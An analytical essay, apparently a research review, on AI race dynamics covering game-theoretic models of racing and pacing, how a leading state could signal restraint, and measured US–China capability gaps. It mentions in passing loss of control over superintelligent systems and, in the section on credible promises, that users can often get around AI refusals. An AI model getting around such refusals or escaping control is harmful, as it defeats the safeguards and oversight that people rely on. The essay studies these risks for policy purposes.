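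The example leaves out the risk of provoking an attack. If building could also start a war as bad as the other outcomes, holding back is the better choice when the chance of such a war is above about 11 percent. Anyone who agrees with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely may put the chance lower, in which case the racer's reply still holds. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10 percent would make holding back better even with no risk of war.

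Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think that assumption is unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In mid-2025 they saw little sign that a race between states had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. If they were right, American racing could have prompted a rival to race when it otherwise would not have.

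Competing companies may keep racing even if they recognize that the prize is bad. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race when the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

### How a likely winner might show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it kept building AI and seemed likely to win the race. They define *trampling* as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would try to convince rivals that it would not trample them even if it easily could.

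They adapt a signalling game from Fearon's work on how states make their threats believable. State A will gain a decisive advantage unless State B attacks first. A is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, while B knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal, which is a cost it pays now or agrees to pay later.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and harms both sides.
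3. If B hasn't attacked, A gains its advantage and decides whether to trample B.

Suppose each side loses 3 in an attack, and B loses 10 if A tramples it. A gains 6 from trampling B if A is aggressive, and nothing if A is restrained. If A leaves B alone, both sides get 0. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 30 percent.

A might try to prove its good intentions by accepting a *sunk cost*, which it bears now whatever it does later. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 3 to prevent the attack. But an aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 9, because it would avoid losing 3 and go on to gain 6. An aggressive A can therefore copy any signal a restrained A is willing to send, so B learns nothing. *Instalment costs*, which A bears later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

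A *tying-hands* signal penalizes A only if it tramples B, as when a leader makes a public promise and would lose credibility by breaking it. An aggressive A would make the promise too, because making it carries no penalty. But if the penalty for breaking it is 7, trampling B would leave an aggressive A worse off by 1, so it keeps the promise. B still doesn't know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to, because neither type would trample it. If the penalty is only 5, an aggressive A breaks the promise and comes out ahead.

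With a *reducible cost*, A gives something up now and gets it back only if it refrains from trampling. This works in the same way if what A gives up is worth more than what it would gain by trampling, though in the game A also loses it if B attacks anyway.

In this basic game, an aggressive state would copy any signal. Patell and Guest find an exception when such a state also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might build its own superintelligence. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 4 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking its promise is 10. After making the promise, it would lose 4 whether it trampled B or not. It would rather be attacked at once and lose 3, so only a restrained A makes the promise. The signal works with tying-hands and reducible costs, but B could hardly count on facing an aggressor that would choose immediate war over a promise of restraint.

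### What could make the promise believable

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to matter to a state that is about to dominate the world. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments might no longer be able to. Leaders can also change, though a large enough penalty would restrain the new ones too. In the example, B attacks even after seeing the signal if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive and ignore its promise.

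Patell and Guest consider reducible costs one of the more promising signals because they don't rely on reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a cash deposit with a repayment date, this arrangement could last indefinitely. An aggressive United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to confront both the host and the rival at the same time. But chips that seem valuable today could be worth little to a country with superintelligence.

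Other measures would make trampling harder or impossible. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with it, an idea close to the one Delaney considered. But users can often get around such refusals, and rivals would need to know that there were no secret systems without them. Engineers might design weapons that fire only in response to an attack, but they would have to stop the owner from faking one. A weapon that won't work inside certain borders is easier to design, because it only has to detect its location.

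For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest a combination of measures: regular diplomacy, respect for sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, leaders with a record of restraint, and more congressional oversight of first strikes and covert action. They think none of these would be enough alone, and some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead others to think that such weapons were close.

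These measures might still work because B doesn't have to be certain of A's intentions. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that A will get one if it is, and an 80 percent chance that A would then trample B. The chance of all three is about 51 percent, above the 30 percent at which B attacks. A can prevent the attack by bringing the chance that it would trample B below about 47 percent. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, A would have to bring that chance below 30 percent.

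Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very difficult to make if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, but more feasible if rivals have realistic doubts. Even a fully credible promise would address only the danger of war. It would not keep the AI under control, and of the measures above, only congressional oversight would do much to limit the power of the people running it.

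### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes steps for the United States and China to take before anyone has a decisive advantage. They would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. He admits that there is too little trust for the promises to work alone, so the most important part of his plan is resilience. Each country would disperse and protect its data centres, build spare capacity, and prepare its infrastructure to keep working after an attack. Each would also keep the means to retaliate, which he considers the real source of nuclear peace during the Cold War.

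The plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Mazarr expects this partly because people will still need years to test discoveries and manufacture new products. Neither side would then face a single moment of defeat. In the bargaining model, too, a side that declined slowly had no reason to fight. Mazarr accepts that a sudden threshold could change this.

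If governments expect a sudden threshold, protecting data centres could provoke an attack. A rival that could destroy the data centres this year but not next year would have a reason to attack this year. The safest time to protect them is therefore early, while the rival still expects no decisive system and has little reason to risk a war.

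## The case that shared danger can stop both sides

Clausewitz's claim that only one of two rivals can have a reason to wait fails for two AI developers if the same disaster could ruin both. Suppose each can deploy a system that is worth 25 to whoever deploys it first, provided it is safe. Deploying it costs 10 and carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each developer 100. A developer that deploys today can expect a payoff of 0.8 × 25 − 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −10, while the other expects to lose 20. If further safety research first cuts the chance of disaster to 4 percent, the developer that deploys expects to gain 10 and the other expects to lose only 4. Both therefore do better by waiting, whichever eventually deploys.

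Both sides still may not wait, since each may expect the other to go ahead. Recent models give different results on whether a shared danger can stop a race, mainly because they use different assumptions about what one side does when the other stops.

### A disaster that deters nobody

Tan's model is the most pessimistic, and the example above is a simple version of it. Let *V* be the prize for deploying first, *q* the chance that the system is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* each side's loss in a disaster. Deploying first is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. A developer whose rival deploys first gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so following is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so leading beats following whenever *V* is more than *I*/*q*, regardless of the size of *D*.

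With *q* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, a developer deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5. But it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 37.5, because the prize also has to cover an expected loss of 20 from disaster. Between these two values, a developer deploys even though it expects a loss, because it would lose more if its rival went first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize reached 62.5.

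A worse disaster makes the region wider. If *D* rises to 1,000, developers still deploy at 12.5, but deployment doesn't break even until the prize reaches 262.5. (One of the paper's propositions gives the width of the region the wrong sign, but the algebra supports the claim.)

The full model gives the same thresholds when second place is worth nothing. If the loser keeps a share *S* of the prize, the threshold for deploying becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*). A 20 percent share raises the threshold from 12.5 to 20.8, and a 40 percent share raises it to 62.5, which closes the region. A regulator could get the same result by making the first developer post a deposit of twice *D*, which it would lose if its system is unsafe. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

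The full model also lets the prize fluctuate and the system become safer over time. The model assumes that doubling the time spent on safety research squares the chance of failure, which is why that chance fell from 20 percent to 4 percent in the example. But these features don't affect the thresholds, which come from comparing leading with following at a single moment. The developers in Tan's model never compare deploying now with both sides delaying.

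### What the rival would do otherwise

The cost of the disaster cancels out of a developer's decision only if the rival is sure to deploy when the developer doesn't. With a prize of 25, which is inside the suicide region, deploying is worth −10 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20, but if neither deploys, both get 0. The developer should therefore deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the rival otherwise would. A larger disaster raises that threshold. If *D* is 1,000, deploying is worth −190 and the rival's deployment −200, so the chance has to be above 95 percent.

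Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on this assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives, so Tan sets the value of waiting at 0, and a worse disaster then does deter a first strike. With the numbers above, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan treats AI differently because the race has already begun, which makes a rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

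That may describe some rivals. But both developers in the model have the same payoffs, and at a prize of 25, each deploys only because it expects the other to. If each expected the other to hold back, both would be right to hold back.

Tan relies on the same assumption in predicting that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. Such an accident might make developers fear a larger loss, but that fear would have no effect if each were sure the other would deploy. The accident could also convince them that their systems are less likely to be safe than they had thought. If *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold for deploying rises from 12.5 to 20, even if the rival is certain to deploy.

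A warning shot could have the opposite effect on a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Letting the rival go first then means an expected loss of 30 instead of 20, so the developer would be willing to deploy even a system with no commercial value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*. Two developers can both reason this way, though at most one can be right about whose system is safer.

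### When one firm's stop halts the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger comes only from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

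A firm that continues a little longer raises its future profits by some proportion but risks losing all of them. It therefore compares how fast its profits would grow if its rival stood still with the hazard rate. If another year of progress would add 30 percent to its profits, it should continue while the hazard rate is below 30 percent a year and stop once the rate passes that level.

Suppose both firms have reached that point and one stops. The other could now take the lead, but the growth it would gain no longer justifies the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee that stopping will end the danger instead of handing the market to its rival, so it has no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond this point if both firms are known to be rational and each immediately sees when the other stops.

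*Racing to Ruin* reaches a different conclusion from Tan because its firms respond differently when a rival holds back. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so a developer can't reduce the danger by holding back. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* can remove the danger completely, because its rival follows. But if being ahead were worth enough, the second firm's profits would still be growing faster than the hazard rate, and it would carry on alone.

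Both sides may stop at a point that is far from safe. The table uses inputs from one of the paper's examples, in which the hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| | Firms split the market evenly whatever they do | A firm that gets ahead gains market share |
|---|---|---|
| Profit growth from continuing, at equal capability | 30% a year | 80% a year |
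| Latest point at which both stop | 1.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Chance of a disaster by then | 22% | 78% |

In Fudenberg and Koh's calculated equilibrium for the second column, both firms continue to the latest point. Shared danger stops them, but a disaster is more likely than not to happen first.

The result also depends on the danger disappearing when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing systems remain dangerous, a firm should compare its profit growth with how fast the danger is increasing, since stopping no longer makes it safe. By that rule, with an interest rate of 10 percent, the firms in the first column still stop after a year, but those in the second never do. Firms that already face severe danger have little future profit to protect, so they lose less by adding to it.

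### Slow news and distrust

If a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind while the danger continues, so racing forever can become an equilibrium.

Two firms can keep racing forever if each is slow enough to notice that the other has stopped, and how slow depends on how dangerous racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice. If firms notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they race somewhat longer than they would if every stop were visible at once.

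Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, neither firm ever stops if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms can either race forever or both stop at an agreed moment. Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if the race would otherwise never end.

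These thresholds are low because a firm that stops alone has little to lose. If its rival never stops, a disaster is certain eventually, so the firm that stops only earns less until then. Stopping alone is worth 0.7 years of current profits, racing to the end 1.2, and a joint stop 10. In Tan's model, by contrast, a rival that goes ahead will probably succeed and take the whole prize. A developer therefore needs to trust its rival more before stopping if it thinks the rival could win safely.

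Faster news can also prevent a stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Race forever, or both stop at an agreed moment |
| Between 7 and 28 months | Only race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Stop, since a firm can now gain by going first |

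When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, a firm that skips the agreed time and waits for proof that its rival has stopped will spend a long time in danger, so it may as well stop on schedule. When news travels faster, waiting for proof adds little danger, but if both firms wait, neither stops. News has to travel faster still before a firm can stop first and count on a rational rival to follow soon enough.

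Tan sees another drawback in transparency. Monitoring eases the pressure to race when it shows that the rival is years from being able to deploy. But a developer that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system if it is behind. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

### Racing, pacing or either

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time, including restarting after a stop, as real companies can. The paper followed Amodei's call for the industry to pace the frontier. *Pacing* here means advancing only as fast as safety does. In the model, safety research progresses at a fixed rate, slower than development at full speed, and danger exists only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

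An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent, and safety advances half as fast as full-speed development. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, they grow by 5 percent, which is 5 percentage points less. A leader that paces while its rival keeps racing loses 20 points of growth, because its own progress is halved and its rival's isn't.

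If the hazard rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, these two costs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard rate while capability is ahead of safety | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between 5% and 20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

Below 5 percent, each firm loses less from the danger than from slower growth, so either would abandon joint pacing. Above 20 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, since only the leader's capability creates danger. Between these rates, both firms prefer joint pacing to a race, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless. These results concern two simple strategies. More complicated ones can lead to other outcomes, and in some cases two firms can do better by taking turns to develop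 than by pacing.

If the hazard rate is 10 percent and firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year, joint pacing is worth about 14 years of current profits to each firm, and racing is worth about 8. If one firm abandons joint pacing, its rival soon races too, so the first firm gives up about 14 years of profits for about 8. But a firm already racing a rival that won't slow down does best to keep racing.

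Firms can also wait too long to start pacing. If capability is already ahead of safety, two equal firms have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger during the pause. In this example, both are willing to pause for up to about 4.3 years, but prefer to race if safety needs longer. Firms that want to pace therefore have a reason to start before capability gets too far ahead.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that pace give up less growth. If safety advances three quarters as fast as full-speed development instead of half as fast, the boundaries fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2.5 and 10 percent. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research could end the waiting because it made going ahead less risky, whereas here it lets firms develop faster without danger.

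### What decides between racing and pacing

In the middle region, the same incentives make it a game-theoretic equilibrium for both firms to race and also for both to pause. Clausewitz thought a balance of forces couldn't explain why armies stand still. Equilibrium can explain why neither firm breaks a pause, but in this region it can't explain why they paused instead of racing. That explanation has to come from what the firms believe, what they can see or what they have done before.

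A numerical example in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows how a leader's decision to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm with a small lead is considering whether to slow to the pace of safety and let its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing too and earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival also slows down, the paper's formulas imply that the leader earns about 7 percent more than if it had raced throughout. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

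The leader loses little by finding out whether its rival would pace after catching up, because in this case it gives up only a small lead. If its lead were three times as large, it would not slow down even if it were certain the rival would pace. A larger lead makes this leader less cautious because it earns more while it stays ahead, whereas the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues becomes more cautious.

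What firms can see matters because they develop models internally before releasing them. A firm that appears to be pacing could be racing in secret and building a lead its rival can't undo. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate the longest gap between development and deployment at which pacing can survive. In the invented example above, it depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard rate | Longest gap at which joint pacing can survive |
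|---|---|
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 10% a year | 4.5 years |
| 20% a year or more | No limit |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the gap by reporting on models before their release. But they assume that a hidden model neither earns money nor causes harm until the firm deploys it. If a firm uses a hidden model for its own research, an accident could happen before any outsider knows the model exists.

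Finally, firms may base their choices on what happened before. Pacing can be sustained if each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever after any breach. Two pairs of firms with identical prospects could then behave differently because one pair had a breach years ago. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. In practice, this strategy would be dangerous because a false report of cheating could start a permanent race. The model avoids this problem by assuming that reports are accurate, even if late.

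### Models in which each side chooses once

In other models, each side chooses only once. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies two equally placed players. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

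Tan says the difference from Abraham and colleagues arises because they model the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way. But the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers are also already racing, and they can still stop. It matters more whether a rival will also hold back when it sees one side do so.

Cooperation is also harder when each side chooses only once. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that neither side can risk stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see each other's speed and respond immediately. They never face a prisoner's dilemma if they start level and safety keeps up. They can sustain joint pacing whenever it is at least as good for both as a race. The dilemma could return if each firm had to choose only once or could hide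 its progress for long enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) gives the most detailed account of the case where each side chooses only once. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. The harm from losing control is *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

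Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If *C* is below about 1.6, both race, even though both would be better off pausing. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they can either both race or both pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the prize makes restraint easier here, as it does in Tan's model.

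In this model, the risk of disaster still matters to a state choosing between racing and pausing, because a state that pauses might still win, and it would win safely. If one state pauses alone, the chance of a disaster falls from 15 percent to about 12 percent. However, this pause is not much like the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues defend, because if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A real moratorium would leave both states without superintelligence for as long as it lasted, so it could be harder to sustain than these figures suggest.

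Roussel and colleagues argue that decision-makers' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity. This evidence shows that concern had spread, but not how governments weigh a loss of control against losing to a rival, and the boundaries depend on that comparison.

The outcome also changes if one state is ahead. In the last column below, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

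| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 5, the lead helps because the leader is willing to pause whatever its rival does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. At a cost of 3, the leader still pauses, but the follower takes advantage of this by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, a gain it considers worth the danger. The leader keeps pausing because it still wins 62 percent of the time, and the extra chance of winning from racing isn't worth the added danger.

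## How long AI leads last and what they buy

A leader that hurries usually expects imitators to close the gap, while a follower that hurries expects the gap to widen once AI systems take over AI research. Researchers' measurements since 2023 give some evidence of how fast these gaps are growing or shrinking.

### Leads between American companies

Many of the comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

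OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its March 2023 release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. These figures date from around July 2026, when Epoch AI announced the analysis in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

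The median measures how long individual models lead, so a lead can end when a company releases a better model of its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March 2026, about a point above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the month before, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro surpassed GPT-5.4 Pro in April. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals roughly four weeks of progress.

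On this evidence, a leading American company's position relative to its rivals rises or falls for no more than a few months at a time. The company will probably lose first place soon and may well regain it, so the prospect of losing it is a weak reason to hurry.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Its second comparison, between open-weight and closed models, largely overlaps with the first because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The second comparison uses a looser test, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the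 index.

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
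|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models (CAISI) | 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only (Barry) | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is largely a result of the looser test. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 index points in early 2026, and the leaders took six to seven months to gain that much. A lag of six to eight months therefore fits most of the evidence.

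The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Chinese developers have clearly gained ground since then, but they had made most of that gain by 2025, and any trend after that is hard to see.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips abroad and American companies have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. The article gives no method for this estimate, so it is better read as a forecast than as a measurement.

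### Why some measures show near parity

Other published figures make the American lead look negligible. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put the gap at 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

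The LiveBench figure comes from scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Later that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, on which V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The gap between developers can therefore be small on one test and very large on another, and neither gap converts directly into a lead in months.

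Part of the explanation is that developers can tune their models to public tests. Private test sets or hidden answers make up 60 percent of the new Artificial Analysis index. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), switching to this index widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. This counts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet published its parameters. The new index also gives more weight to practical tasks that models must carry out by themselves, so the hidden tests may not account for the whole difference. But Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests.

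Government testing supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested whether an earlier model, Kimi K3, could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) had judged probably the most capable open-weight model when GLM-5.2 was released, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

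Comparisons across several years are also difficult because each benchmark suits only models from a particular period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no fixed set of tests can therefore track the gap from 2023 to 2026. The narrowing on LiveBench is real, but it is weak evidence that China is about to overtake the United States.

### A gap in months is not a gap in power

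Even a well-measured lag in months is a poor guide to how much more the leader's systems can do, because that also depends on how fast models are improving. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A follower that stayed six months behind would have trailed by about 4 points in the first period and 7.5 in the second.

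Suppose the leader, now at 100 points, doubles its pace to 30 points a year because its AI systems have become good enough to speed up its research. The follower is six months behind and still gaining 15 points a year. When it reaches 100 points, it may speed up in the same way, or it may lack the chips to do so.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's score | Follower, if it can speed up at 100 | Follower, if it cannot |
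|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92.5 (6 months behind) | 92.5 (6 months behind) |
| 6 | 115 | 100 (6 months behind) | 100 (6 months behind) |
| 12 | 130 | 115 (6 months behind) | 107.5 (9 months behind) |
| 18 | 145 | 130 (6 months behind) | 115 (12 months behind) |

In both cases the gap in points doubles within six months while the lag in months stays the same. Anyone tracking only the lag wouldn't notice the acceleration until six months after it began.

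Points don't measure power either. Nobody knows how large a lead in points would let one country overcome another's defences. That surely depends on how many chips each country has to run its models, and on what its armed forces and factories can do with them.

### Whether AI research has begun to feed itself

The follower's fear depends on an acceleration like the one in the table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of such an acceleration may already be visible, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic went further and predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

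However, AI can do a lot of research without the process sustaining itself. Suppose one round of improvement takes a company 12 months and makes its research 10 percent faster. If the next round takes 5 percent more work, the company finishes it in about 11.5 months, and if these percentages hold, each round will be shorter than the last. If the next round instead takes 20 percent more work because the easy ideas are gone, it lasts about 13 months, and progress slows unless the company adds chips or people.

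When a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI reports how much of its research is done by AI, the figure helps in estimating how much AI might speed up research, but not how much harder the next round of research will be. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

The pace at which the best models improve is better evidence, because it reflects both. Epoch AI finds that they have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Self-sustaining feedback should have made progress accelerate, especially since developers were also adding chips. The one clear acceleration, in 2024, roughly coincided with the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This suggests that new methods caused it.

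I would not put too much weight on a straight line, though, if it were the only evidence on offer.

 

A point near the top of the index may represent more progress than a point lower down, and companies don't always release their best models. Public evidence up to autumn 2026 shows that AI helps with research, but it doesn't show a self-sustaining acceleration. This evidence can't rule out that such an acceleration is starting inside a company, and it is weak evidence about 2028.

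### The case that there is no race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that there is a closing window. They argue that military AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon, because countries keep accumulating capabilities. In their view, a country could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that anyone who wants to win in that sense should say so openly.

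If they are right, much of the reason for haste disappears. Clausewitz's small state attacks because its position gets worse every year until the conflict is settled. In a race where the lead keeps changing hands and no lead is decisive, a competitor that is behind next year may not be behind in five years.

Their second argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up may also speed up its competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. A release can also help competitors just by showing that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the methods behind it secret, but DeepSeek released its own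 reasoning model, R1, four months later.

However, a lab can copy an idea without matching the product. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch's index, compared with about 143 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead brings lasting profits, since customers can switch to a cheaper or faster model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that consumers can run on their own graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less, so a company can't profit for long from a fixed level of capability. Cloutier and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

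### Adoption and nuclear deterrence

Other sceptics think what matters is how widely a country uses AI, whoever invents it. Amadori and colleagues call one group of these views the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks, but not to produce weapons that let one country prevail over all others.

A short lead in invention can easily disappear during adoption. If the leader's armed forces need three years to put a new capability to use, and a follower that gets it six months later needs only two, the follower has it in service six months before the leader. So a country that adopts quickly has less reason to fear being second to invent.

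Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead can achieve. Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a leader has less to gain from being ahead and a follower has less to fear from being behind. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by hacking.

Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's answer to this. If AI set off an industrial explosion, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This defence would rely on numbers instead of a perfectly timed first strike. But it needs the industrial explosion first, and the rival would probably see the factories and interceptors being built while it could still respond.

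### What the sceptics leave open

The sceptics' evidence about leaks comes mostly from released models. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, or learn that a method works from an unannounced product. A company that kept its best system for its own research would therefore leak much less, and self-improvement would matter most in that situation. Spies could still steal the system, as Arbel and Tokson point out, but they would also need chips to run it.

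Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept some technological leads for decades, including in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Ideas do spread this way, but to the extent that the American lead rests on chips, it resembles the leads that lasted for decades.

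They reply that returns to self-improvement will diminish, with hardware and electricity as the likely bottlenecks, and that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. The second claim follows only if returns diminish fairly fast. In the table above, the follower that speeds up on reaching 100 points stays six months and 15 points behind. If the leader's progress flattened out, the follower would close the gap in points within months, though the leader would still have had a period of unusual advantage.

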